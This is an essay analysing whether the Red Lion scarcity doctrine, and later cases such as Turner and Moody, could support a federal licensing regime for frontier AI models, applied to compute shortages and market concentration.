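# Red Lion v. FCC and the Case for Licensing AI: Can Scarcity Justify It Under the First Amendment?

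## What the Court decided in Red Lion, and why

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) is the leading American decision on the free-speech rights of radio and television stations. The Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, order a broadcaster to give free airtime to a man attacked on one of its programmes, because more people want radio frequencies than the spectrum can hold. This reasoning became known as the scarcity doctrine, which allows government to regulate broadcasters' speech more closely than that of other speakers.

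The federal government has licensed radio stations for more than a century. Could it license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, on the same ground? Under licensing, a company would need government permission to train or release a frontier model. An agency could refuse permission or attach conditions, and doing either without permission would be illegal.

Congress has already moved some way towards licensing AI. In September 2026, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that negotiators wanted to give the government power to block the release of certain AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that a company could challenge a block in federal court, but that the negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power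 the government would hold. A power to block is milder than a licence if a company may release its model unless officials object, but both let officials keep a model from the public. The most advanced models also look scarce, since Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as US companies that have them.

A defender of a licensing law would hope to use *Red Lion* to get an easier test in court. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press, and judges enforce it with tests of different severity, which the U.S. Supreme Court laid out in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, applies when a law burdens speech because of its content, such as a ban on picketing an embassy with signs that criticise its government. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling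 interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, those that treat speech alike whatever its subject or viewpoint, such as a ban on all signs on public property. These laws must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burden no more speech than they need to.

Broadcasting gets gentler treatment than either test would give. The order in *Red Lion* depended on what the station had aired, which for most speakers would bring in strict scrutiny, and the Court upheld it without asking for a compelling interest or the least restrictive means. (If a court decided that releasing a model is not speech at all, the government would need no help from broadcasting law.)

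### The broadcast and the two lawsuits

On 27 November 1964 the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB carried a 15-minute broadcast by the Reverend Billy James Hargis, part of the "Christian Crusade" series. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Hargis said that Cook had lost a newspaper job because he falsely accused city officials, had gone on to write for a publication with Communist ties, and had produced the book to "smear and destroy" Goldwater. Cook asked the station for free time to reply, and it refused. After an exchange of letters, the FCC ruled that the station had to send Cook a tape, transcript or summary of the programme and offer him time on the air, whether or not he would pay for it.

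The FCC was applying its fairness doctrine, a policy with roots in the 1920s that the agency dropped in 1987. The doctrine required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views on them. A station had to pay for the opposing view itself if no sponsor would, and find suitable material if nobody offered any. The rule was stricter for personal attacks, where the station had to offer the time to the person attacked and could not answer on that person's behalf or choose a spokesman.

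While Red Lion, the company that owned WGCB, fought the order, the FCC turned its practice into general rules. The 1967 rules gave a station at most one week to notify the person attacked, supply a script or tape, and offer airtime to reply. A station that endorsed a political candidate had 24 hours to notify the rivals and offer them a chance to reply. The Radio Television News Directors Association challenged these rules, and the federal appeals court in Chicago struck them down for abridging freedom of speech and the press. The appeals court in Washington had upheld the order against Red Lion. The Supreme Court took both cases and on 9 June 1969 decided both for the FCC.

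Seven justices voted, and none dissented. *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission (1969)*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, incorrectly gives the vote as 8–0. The argument transcript in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969) lists eight justices on the bench on 3 April, without William O. Douglas, who took no part in the decision. One of those eight, Abe Fortas, resigned on 14 May, before the decision, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fortas, Abe*. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Nominations* shows that the next new member, Warren Burger, took the oath on 23 June, after the decision. The seven who voted were Byron White, who wrote the opinion, Earl Warren, Black, Harlan, Brennan, Stewart and Marshall.

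### From interference to the rights of listeners

White could draw on the history set out in the Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Under a 1912 law, the Secretary of Commerce issued radio licences but, as the courts read the statute, could not refuse one to a qualified applicant. This did little harm while frequencies outnumbered stations. By November 1925, however, almost 600 stations were on the air, 175 more had applied, and each of the 96 broadcast channels had at least one station. The next year, a federal court and the acting Attorney General concluded that the Secretary could not control a station's frequency, power or hours either. Between July 1926 and February 1927, nearly 200 new stations started up on whatever frequencies they liked, and existing ones changed frequencies and raised their power at will. "With everybody on the air, nobody could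 be heard," the justices wrote. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to decide who could broadcast.

The 1943 case bears on licensing even more directly than *Red Lion* does. The FCC had announced that it would refuse licences to stations with certain kinds of network contract, and the networks objected that it should act only as a traffic officer, keeping signals apart. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that somebody had to choose among the applicants because the spectrum could not hold everyone, and that refusing a licence on valid public-interest grounds did not deny free speech. But the justices warned that the issue would have been "wholly different" if Congress had let the agency choose by applicants' political, economic or social views.

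In 1969 White started from the same physical facts. Two people talking face to face must take turns to be understood. But a voice carries such a short distance that half the country could talk while the other half listened, just as half could publish while the other half read. Radio signals reach much farther and interfere with one another, so only a tiny fraction of the people with the money and skill to broadcast can do it at the same time and be understood.

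The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of 100 people who want licences when there are only 10 frequencies. All 100 may have the same right to a licence, but 90 of them must stay off the air if radio is to work at all. The Court thought it would be strange if the First Amendment, whose purpose is to protect communication, stopped the government from making communication by radio possible.

White's decisive argument was that if nobody has a constitutional right to a frequency, the ten people with licences have no better claim than the ninety without. Their licence is a temporary privilege, which then lasted no more than three years, and the government may attach duties to it. It may require the licensee to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the community and air views that would otherwise be shut out of the spectrum. Giving Fred Cook a few minutes was a modest demand compared with dividing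 each frequency's day or week among everyone who wanted a turn, which White observed Congress could also have done.

The broadcasters saw this as an attack on their freedom to speak. White replied that on the air the rights of viewers and listeners are "paramount". He reasoned that the public has a right to receive a range of political, social and other ideas, and that neither the government nor a private licensee may monopolise the market for them. "There is no sanctuary in the First Amendment for unlimited private censorship," he wrote, in a medium not open to all.

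The broadcasters also argued that stations required to give away airtime might avoid controversial issues, leaving listeners with less debate. White agreed that this would be serious but called the danger speculative. The networks had not said they would stop covering disputed issues, and the FCC could insist on coverage if they did. If experience showed that the rules reduced the volume or quality of coverage, the Court could reconsider.

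White closed by basing the result on three grounds together: the scarcity of frequencies, the government's role in allocating them, and the legitimate claims of people who could not get on the air without government help. He did not say whether any one of them would have been enough alone. Someone who defends an AI licence by showing only that some resource is scarce is therefore making only part of the argument that won in 1969.

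### A shortage with empty channels

White wrote that frequencies were still scarce because demand had kept pace with technology, although broadcasters could argue by the late 1960s that the shortage was over. Aircraft and ships needed reserved frequencies, police and ambulance services were using more of the spectrum, and five million transmitters crowded the "citizens' band" used by private individuals. For television, he cited FCC figures as of 31 August 1968 for VHF (very high frequency), the established band, and UHF (ultra high frequency), which had only recently become commercially viable. A channel counts as taken in these figures if a station was on the air, was authorised, or had only applied.

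| Commercial channels | VHF taken | VHF free | UHF taken | UHF free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 markets | 40 of 40 | 0 | 44 of 45 | 1 |
| Top 50 markets | 157 of 157 | 0 | 136 of 163 | 27 |
| Top 100 markets | 264 of 264 | 0 | 213 of 297 | 84 |

The shortage was clear in the ten largest markets, where only one of 85 commercial channels was available. It was less clear across the top 100 markets, where more than a quarter of the commercial UHF channels were unclaimed, as were half (69 of 138) of the UHF channels reserved for noncommercial stations.

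These gaps did not change the result, partly because the U.S. Supreme Court required rather little proof. It was enough that the spectrum had "more immediate and potential uses than can be accommodated," even if some wavelengths were idle at times. Congress had acted on the shortage in 1927 and reaffirmed it in 1959, and the justices expected the broadcasters to show that conditions had changed radically since then, rather than requiring the FCC to make new findings. That part of the opinion would help a government lawyer defend a new licensing law.

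White's other answer was that the government had helped put the existing stations ahead. Many had won their frequencies through government selection, before newer technology made more frequencies available. Experience, audience habits and network ties then gave them a substantial lead over any newcomer, even one who could now find a free channel. White called these advantages "the fruit of a preferred position conferred by the Government". On that reasoning, a broadcaster owed the public something because a public agency had put it ahead. The reasoning would not cover a company that got ahead by spending its own money. In a footnote, the Court left undecided whether economic scarcity or market power might justify the same rules.

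### What the Court did not approve

White limited the holding. The FCC had not stopped a broadcaster from carrying a particular programme or publishing its own views. Nor did the case involve official censorship of a programme (which the Communications Act of 1934 forbids), a discriminatory refusal to make stations air views shut out of the airwaves, or a government view dominating the air. Such questions, the Court said, "would raise more serious First Amendment issues". WGCB lost some minutes of airtime but remained free to broadcast Hargis every week.

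This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the case to justify licensing AI. The order White upheld made broadcasters give time for a reply, which added a speaker. An order not to release a model keeps it from the public before anyone has used it. If releasing a model counts as speech, such an order looks more like the refusals White said were not at issue than like the order he upheld.

### Why cable television fell outside the doctrine

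Twenty-five years later the government tried to extend the doctrine to cable. A 1992 law required cable systems to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. Cable companies sued, and the government asked the Court to judge the law by the relaxed *Red Lion* standard. In *Turner* the U.S. Supreme Court refused, in a part of the opinion that eight of the nine justices joined. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that special treatment for broadcasting rests on the "unique physical limitations" of the medium. There are more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, and if two of them transmit on the same frequency in the same place, neither can be heard. Cable channels do not interfere with each other, and Kennedy wrote that fibre optics and digital compression might soon remove any practical limit on the number of speakers.

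Cable capacity was limited in 1994. More than half of the systems then operating could carry between 30 and 53 channels, and programmers competed for places on them. Kennedy also acknowledged that cable companies string their wires over public property and may depend on local authorities' permission to exist at all. Neither fact brought the case under *Red Lion*. The Court evidently distinguished a limit that engineers can raise from one set by the spectrum, and it did not accept the need for official permission as a substitute for a physical limit. It also rejected the government's fallback argument that the broadcast cases really rested on a malfunctioning market. The Court chose intermediate scrutiny for the cable law and sent the case back for more evidence. It left the scarcity doctrine in place for broadcasting, while noting that courts and commentators had criticised it from the start.

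The broadcasting cases and *Turner* together suggest four features to look for in any possible analogue to spectrum. The justices never presented them as a formal test, and *Turner* relies mostly on the physical limit and interference.

- **A physical limit on the number of speakers.** Does nature cap how many people can use the medium, or only cost and present capacity?
- **Mutual interference.** Does one person's use spoil another's, as two stations on the same frequency do?
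- **Government allocation.** Did the government hand out the resource, so that those who hold it owe their position to an official choice?
- **A remedy that shares access.** Does the law let in people who were shut out, as Cook's reply time did, or does it shut out more?

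## Whether a shortage of computing power counts as scarcity

Compute, meaning the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models, is the most obvious counterpart to broadcast spectrum in a scarcity argument. Nobody appears to have published a defence of AI licensing based on scarce compute, so a defender would have to build one from the broadcasting cases.

A supporter of licensing could argue that a shortage of computing power counts as scarcity under *Red Lion*. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips working together, a building to house them and enough electricity to run them, and only a few companies can pay for all that. Chips, power and grid connections are all in short supply, so even a rich newcomer may have to wait. Many more people want to build frontier models than the hardware can serve. In *Red Lion*, the Court found scarcity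 on roughly the same basis, even though some channels were idle, and it left open whether economic scarcity might justify the same rules. On this argument, if Congress found that computing power was scarce, a court should defer to that finding and let the government license those who get to use it.

Cameron (2024), in *It's Time to End the Zombie Reign of Red Lion Broadcasting*, feared an argument of this kind, though she was writing about social media. She expected lawmakers who want to control private internet companies to rely on *Red Lion*, and she urged the Supreme Court to overrule it before claims of scarcity spread to other new technologies.

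### Chips and frequencies

The number of chips has no fixed natural limit, because manufacturers can build more factories and utilities can build more power stations. Building them takes years, so anyone who needs chips now faces a real shortage. But cable capacity was also short in 1994, when the Supreme Court declined to apply the scarcity doctrine to cable.

Computing power also lacks the interference that made radio unusable in 1926. Two companies can train models at the same time without disrupting each other. They cannot use the same chip at the same moment, but two publishers cannot share a printing press that way either, and the one who loses out looks for another press. The electricity grid is more like radio, because too many data centres drawing power at once could cause a blackout for everyone. That risk would justify rules on who may connect and when, but the rules would apply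 equally to other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, and would give officials no reason to examine what a model can do.

In *Red Lion*, the Court gave the example of 100 applicants for 10 frequencies. Suppose that 100 developers each need 1,000 chips for a year to train a frontier model, and the country has 10,000 chips. Only ten can train, the same ratio as in the Court's example. Without government allocation, all 100 broadcasters would transmit and none would be heard, whereas ten developers would outbid the other ninety, buy the chips they need and finish their models. Radio could not work at all until somebody assigned the frequencies, but a law assigning chips would only change who gets them.

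The supply of chips can also grow, but developers keep using more compute to stay at the frontier. If the stock of chips doubles every year, whether the shortage ends depends on how fast their use of compute grows.

| Year | Chips in the country | Developers who could train the year-0 model | Frontier runs possible if each needs 2x the chips every year | Frontier runs possible if each needs 3x the chips every year |
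|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 160 | 10 | 1 |

By year 4 there are enough chips for all 100 developers to train a model as large as the original ones, with plenty left over. The last two columns are better for a defender of licensing. Supply has grown sixteenfold, yet no more companies can train a frontier model than before, or only one can. That could be a lasting shortage, but it is a shortage of places at the frontier, and it lasts because the leading companies keep making their training runs bigger. Unlike the ninety people without a frequency, who cannot broadcast at all, the ninety developers without a frontier run can still train and publish what was a frontier model a few years earlier.

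### If everything is scarce

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the scarcity argument in 1959, ten years before the Court adopted it in *Red Lion*. In the passages that Cameron quotes, Coase pointed out that the number of Rembrandts is fixed and that people auction them. Land and labour are limited too, and buyers compete for them by offering more money.

Coase thought the chaos on the air had come from a lack of property rights. There would also be chaos if one person could plant a crop on a field, another could build a house on it, and a third could knock the house down to park cars. The usual solution is to give someone exclusive rights to the field and let others buy them. Coase argued that the government could have done the same with frequencies and let the market decide who used them.

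Hazlett, Oh and Clark (2010), in *The Overly Active Corpse of Red Lion*, took this further. Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, and his co-authors argued that frequencies are no more physically scarce than paper, water or diamonds, because owners can divide them by time, split them into narrower bands or hold them jointly. They also noted that the FCC has auctioned licences since 1994, so the government now sells many of the rights that the Court had thought only officials could assign. The next auction of FM radio permits shows how far things have moved from 100 applicants for 10 frequencies. According to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026), the agency is offering permits for 132 new stations and received 60 applications to take part. (One bidder may want several permits, so some channels may still attract competition.)

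If reliance on a costly and limited input were enough to trigger the scarcity doctrine, the doctrine would also cover newspapers. Newsprint is finite, presses are expensive, and most people who would like to own a daily paper cannot afford one. *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that a typical American in the 1790s could get only one or two newspapers, yet Congress did not make those papers give space to every candidate. A defender of the compute argument would have to explain why the government may license AI developers when chips run short but may not license newspapers when paper runs short. Interference justifies treating radio differently from newspapers, but that reasoning does not apply to chips.

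*Turner* tied the scarcity doctrine to the physical limits of broadcasting. That is an obstacle for a defender of licensing, who might use Coase to argue that spectrum is a resource like any other, so the Court should allow closer regulation of chips as it did of spectrum.

### What defenders of the doctrine say

The doctrine's defenders have a decent reply to Coase, but it does not help much with AI. In The Regulatory Review's *No Need for the Supreme Court to Revisit the Fairness Doctrine*, Daniel Suhr of the Center for American Rights argues that the airwaves are still public property and still scarce, with phones, navigation and the military competing for them. Only one company can use a frequency at a time. He compares a broadcaster to a company that a city hires to run its public park. The city may require that company to treat all viewpoints alike.

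Trouillard (2024) also argues that scarcity alone did not justify the fairness doctrine, and that the government could impose public duties on broadcasters because it had given them legal entitlements. This argument avoids much of Coase's objection. The government could have sold the spectrum outright, but it gave stations exclusive use instead, so it could ask for something in return.

The FCC now makes the same case. Its public notice (FCC, 2026) told television stations that the government picks one licensee for a channel, excludes everyone else and charges nothing for spectrum that would be worth billions at auction. Reason's *Brendan Carr Says He Can Police TV Journalism* (2026) disputes that the spectrum is free, comparing broadcast licences to New York taxi permits, which later owners had to buy. It also quotes a 2005 paper by John Berresford, then an FCC attorney, who wrote that finite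 spectrum did not by itself require intrusive regulation. The Federalist Society's *Expression Over Radio Waves Is Not Exempt from the First Amendment* similarly argues that scarcity creates a need to manage interference, which officials can do without regulating what anyone says.

This defence weakens the compute argument, whether or not it is right about television. It relies mainly on the government's gift, and a company that buys chips with its own money has received no such gift. In its notice, the FCC distinguished cable and the internet from broadcasting because they "do not involve the government picking and excluding speakers."

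### When the government hands out the chips

The scarcity argument would be stronger if Congress responded to a shortage by having an agency decide which developers may buy advanced chips. The winners would owe their position to a government choice, as White said many early broadcasters did, and the agency could claim to be choosing among applicants who cannot all succeed. This arrangement would resemble the one the Court upheld in 1943 more closely than any other arrangement for AI would.

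But Congress would have created the need for that choice. Officials had to assign frequencies because open access had produced interference. If they stopped assigning chips, developers would go back to buying them. If a court applied gentler review because an agency issued permits, the government could ration any input to speech, including newsprint, and then cite the rationing as its authority to regulate the speakers. The Supreme Court did not go that far in *Red Lion*, and in *Turner* it gave no weight to cable companies' need for official permission.

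More modest public programmes are easier to defend, but they reach fewer companies. Export controls limit which foreign buyers can get advanced chips and do not choose among American developers. The government can attach conditions when it leases federal land for a data centre or lends researchers time on its own computers. Suhr's comparison with a public park fits those cases fairly well. But a developer that disliked the conditions could build on private land with its own chips, and a licensing law would have to bind that developer too.

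### A remedy for a different problem

Even if compute were as scarce as spectrum, the scarcity doctrine would support a different kind of law from AI licensing. It lets the government restrict some speakers to protect the speech of others. If a hundred people apply for ten radio frequencies, for example, the agency turns away ninety so that listeners can hear the other ten. The reply rule in *Red Lion* had a similar purpose, since it made a station share its frequency with a person it had attacked.

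A safety agency refuses a licence because a model is dangerous. Suppose that ten companies train frontier models, ninety other developers lack the chips to do so, and tests show that three of the ten models would help a user make a biological weapon. The agency would block those three, but none of the ninety could then train a model unless the blocked companies gave up their hardware. The agency would block all ten models if all were dangerous and approve all ten if all were safe, regardless of how many chips the country had.

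In radio, the case for choosing among applicants disappears once there are enough frequencies for everyone. But plentiful compute makes AI's safety problem worse, because more people can train a dangerous model. If the government relied on scarcity to defend AI licensing, its legal argument would weaken as the practical need for the law grew.

The scarcity argument fits worst when the licence controls the release of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Publishing weights does not use up a channel that someone else needs. It lets other people run and adapt a frontier model that they could not afford to train, so refusing a licence to publish leaves those people with less than they would otherwise have.

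A law that followed *Red Lion* more closely would require large owners of computing power to rent some of it to universities or small developers at a fair price. Such a law would respond to the shortage, but it would still face the objections about interference and government allocation, and it would do nothing to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

### A precedent in dispute

Lower courts still apply the scarcity doctrine. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an FCC finding that Gray Television had broken a limit on owning top-rated stations in Anchorage (Eleventh Circuit, 2025). The court used rational-basis review, which requires only that a rule be rationally connected to a legitimate goal and is much easier for the government to satisfy than intermediate scrutiny. It noted that critics have attacked the scarcity rationale but that the Supreme Court has not overturned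 cases like *Red Lion*. The ownership limit was content-neutral and applied to every station, which made it easy to uphold. Courts sometimes review broadcast rules more strictly. In *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the D.C. Circuit applied the tougher "exacting scrutiny" to a rule that makes stations disclose programming provided by foreign governments, but still upheld it.

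The FCC has used its powers over broadcasters much more aggressively under its chairman, Brendan Carr. In 2025 it invited comments on a complaint that the CBS station in New York had distorted the news. The equal-time rule requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer the same to rivals, but news programmes are exempt. In January 2026 the FCC signalled that fewer programmes would qualify for this exemption, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action*. One target was the ABC talk show *The View*. ABC replied that the FCC had settled the matter in 2002 by treating the show as a news programme (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*).

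In April 2026 the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned television stations to apply for license renewal years early. Its official reason was possible employment discrimination at Disney, ABC's parent company, but Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026) reports that Carr also wanted to consider whether the stations served the public interest. A month later the FCC issued its notice to broadcasters, which cited *Red Lion* repeatedly and listed early renewal among the actions the agency could take against a station that fell short.

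On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan, of the federal trial court in Washington, stopped the review with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the case. She concluded that ABC was likely to prove that the government was punishing it for speech President Trump disliked. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the FCC to take away ABC's licences. According to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters, the order also bars the FCC from using threats to change ABC's editorial decisions, and Carr has suggested that the agency will appeal.

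The injunction rests on retaliation, so it does not decide whether the scarcity doctrine is sound, and only the Supreme Court could overrule *Red Lion*. But it is relevant to White's 1969 view that the danger of broadcasters avoiding controversy was speculative. ABC's lawyers told AliKhan that the network had put an interview with a Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and that *The View* had stopped inviting candidates before the 2026 elections. Hazlett and colleagues, citing older evidence, say the complaints behind *Red Lion* were part of an organised campaign to intimidate broadcasters with particular views, and that radio data from after 1987 suggest the fairness doctrine had discouraged speech.

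AliKhan found that starting an early review was enough to chill speech, because ABC's stations stood to lose their licences. An AI developer that needed an agency's approval for every new model could be in a similar position, and might keep quiet about the government even if the agency had never refused it approval.

Many writers want *Red Lion* discarded. In The Regulatory Review, law professor Richard Pierce's *The Supreme Court Should Overturn the Fairness Doctrine* (2025) called on the Court to overrule it, while a reply, *Congress Should Eliminate the FCC's Public Interest Authority* (2025), calls for Congress to act instead. The Cato Institute (2026) answered the May notice with Coase's point that property rights could have served the purpose of licences. ITIF quotes the FCC's 1987 conclusion that scarcity no longer justified a different First Amendment standard for broadcasters. Suhr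 replies that overruling *Red Lion* would disturb a line of cases, and that the justices declined to do so in 2009 and 2012, with only Clarence Thomas inviting a challenge.

Suhr may be right about that. But a defender of AI licensing needs the Court to extend *Red Lion* to a new technology, not just leave it in place, and the Court has refused to extend it to cable or the internet.

### A right to compute

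Some opponents of AI regulation argue instead that the First Amendment protects a "right to compute". Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* illustrates both sides with a hypothetical government ban on training or using models above a certain size. Supporters of the ban would say it limits computation and affects expression only incidentally. Opponents would reply that people use generative AI to make prose, pictures and music, so a cap on computation is largely a cap on expression.

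The article also reports that some federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code. That does not mean it protects everything a computer does. Writing software for a driverless car may be expressive, but using it to steer the car through traffic is not. A frontier model can write a poem or break into a computer network, so it seems too broad to claim either that all computing is protected or that limits on training never affect speech.

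Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and a challenger does not have to show that a particular use of a computer is speech. But a state statute cannot limit Congress's power, so the act would not protect a developer from a valid federal licensing law.

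## Whether market concentration can take the place of scarcity

A defender of AI licensing who drops the argument that chips are scarce can point instead to the three US companies that Reuters named as having the most advanced models. The defender could argue that if so few companies supply the systems people use to look things up and write, they have as much power over public debate as broadcasters had in 1969, and the government should be as free to regulate them.

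Footnote 28, at the end of *Red Lion*, leaves some room for this argument. There the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned two other defences of the fairness doctrine and put both aside. One was economic scarcity, which the footnote defined narrowly to mean that the FCC might limit entry on economic grounds and license no more stations than the market could support. The government would be causing that shortage. A defender of AI licensing who says that few companies can afford to train a frontier model is describing a different kind of economic scarcity, because no agency has capped the number of developers.

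The footnote's other argument fits AI better. Under it, Congress does not abridge free speech when it increases the number of voices that reach the public and limits the power of "those who sit astride the channels of communication", even if nothing is scarce. The Court cited *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States*, decided three months earlier, where it applied antitrust law to two Tucson newspapers that fixed prices and pooled profits. Later cases settled much of what the footnote left open.

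### Newspapers and stations in the 1970s

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature. A state law required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's character to print the candidate's reply free, with equal space and prominence. The law resembled the FCC's personal-attack rule for broadcasters. Its supporters argued that starting a newspaper had been cheap in 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, but that a few owners now controlled most of what people read.

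In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court set out this argument at length and then unanimously struck the law down. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) recounts that the justices saw no difference between making editors print something and forbidding them to print something else, and that the law would have failed even if it had cost the paper nothing. The justices also expected editors to avoid controversy so as not to owe anyone a reply, a danger White had called speculative for broadcasters five years earlier. The *Tornillo* opinion did not mention *Red Lion*.

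Concentration mattered more when the owner needed a broadcast licence. In 1975 the FCC barred anyone who owned a daily newspaper from acquiring a radio or television station in the same community. It let most existing combinations continue but ordered 16 to break up because they had an effective local monopoly. In *FCC v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the rules in full, without dissent.

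The FCC had little evidence, since studies of joint ownership conflicted and it had found no pattern of abuse, but it thought even a small gain in diversity was worth pursuing. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that judgement because somebody had to allocate frequencies anyway, and the First Amendment did not stop the FCC from doing so in a way that spread ownership. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion cited *Tornillo* to note that similar efforts might be unconstitutional for print. Although the FCC was worried about concentration, its power to act came from scarcity. An AI agency could not use this reasoning unless it already had another valid ground for requiring licences.

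### Market power in *Turner*

In *Turner*, the government argued that "market dysfunction" justified applying the broadcast standard to cable. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the cable market had structural defects, but it said that the broadcast cases rested on the physical characteristics of broadcasting, and that merely asserting that a speech market has failed does not entitle the government to an easier test.

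The government also argued that the cable law was a kind of antitrust law for one industry, so courts should uphold it as long as it was rational. It relied on *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), which White had quoted in *Red Lion*. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, let members obstruct applications from their local competitors, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse it from the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. But the Sherman Act applies to every industry, and Justice Kennedy replied in *Turner* that laws singling out the press, or part of it, carry a particular danger of abuse and always need closer review.

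Market power helped the government only after that. The cable companies cited *Tornillo* to argue for strict scrutiny, since the law made them carry stations they had not chosen. Kennedy answered that a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop its readers from buying another paper, whereas a cable operator owns the wire into the home and can silence a competitor "with a mere flick of the switch." The Court called this control a bottleneck. The First Amendment allows the government to stop a private company from using physical control of such a pathway to cut off other people's speech.

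Because of the bottleneck, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny, but not the still more lenient standard that applies to broadcast regulation under *Red Lion*. The cable law also had to be content-neutral, and Kennedy stressed that it covered nearly every cable system in the country, exempting only those with fewer than 300 subscribers. He contrasted it with a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that had fallen on a handful of newspapers, which the Court had struck down in 1983. A law written with three AI companies in mind would be harder to defend because it would resemble the Minnesota tax in this respect.

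### The evidence that saved the cable law

Kennedy and three other justices said that even under intermediate scrutiny, the government had to show that the harm was "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve it. The government had an FCC survey in which about 20 percent of cable systems reported having dropped or refused a local station at least once, but it had no evidence that those stations had then gone bankrupt or lost serious money. The Court sent the case back to the trial court, and it returned after 18 months with tens of thousands of pages of evidence.

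In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The new record showed that only one percent of communities had more than one cable system. Cable systems had dropped 1,261 broadcast stations for at least a year, and many had a motive to drop stations because their owners also owned cable channels or competed with the stations for advertising. The law's burden on cable companies was modest. Stations had gained 5,880 cable channels through the law, but cable companies had met their obligations from unused capacity 87 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent of systems had not had to drop any programming.

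The other side also had good evidence. Only 31 stations had gone off the air during the years without such a law, while 263 new ones had started. The majority said its job was to ask whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether that conclusion was right. It also said Congress did not have to wait for the whole harm to occur.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote, refused to join the part of the reasoning that relied on unfair competition. He voted for the law because it preserved a choice of programmes for people without cable, and he thought the cable wire was a bottleneck whether or not its owner abused it. Only four justices upheld the law on the ground of unfair competition, so the case is weaker support for breaking up economic power than it may seem.

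*Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC (1997)*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, suggested that the ruling might signal a new willingness to defer to Congress on technology. It said a pending case about internet indecency would probably show whether the Court had become more deferential. Three months later, the Court struck down the internet restrictions in that case, *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*.

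### What *Moody* said about rebalancing speech

The question arose for large social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted the companies' freedom to remove or demote posts, partly because officials thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Texas was likely to lose over feeds such as Facebook's, because choosing and arranging posts under a company's own content standards is expressive, like editing a newspaper, and a state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

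Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, called the platforms "modern public squares". The majority did not think that their importance gave Texas the power it wanted. Kagan accepted that people need access to information from many sources and said that government may protect that access in various ways, including by enforcing competition laws. What it may not do is correct private speakers' opinions. If AI companies' models lean to one side politically, *Moody* makes that a very poor reason for a licence. (Whether a model's output counts as the company's speech is a separate question.)

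### Does any AI company control the only path to a user?

The cable figures show why counting companies is not enough to tell whether a market has a bottleneck, even when only three companies lead it. In 1989 the ten largest cable companies together served about 54 percent of subscribers, and none had a national monopoly. But the bottleneck was local, so even a company with one percent of the country's subscribers could cut a station off from every cable home in its town.

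AI can have the opposite pattern. Suppose one company answered 70 percent of the questions Americans put to chatbots. Antitrust officials might well take an interest, but the company could not stop its users from opening a rival's website on the same phone that evening. Other developers also publish the weights of models that trail the leaders, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a leading company's permission. In this respect, a dominant chatbot resembles the *Miami Herald* more than a cable system.

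The companies that sit between developers and users are better candidates. Apple decides which apps most American iPhone owners can install. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud business and rent out the computers on which many models run. All three also have their own models, stakes in other developers, or both. Cable companies had a similar conflict of interest. In the late 1980s, 64 percent of new cable channels had owners with ties to cable systems, and Congress concluded that operators would favor their own channels.

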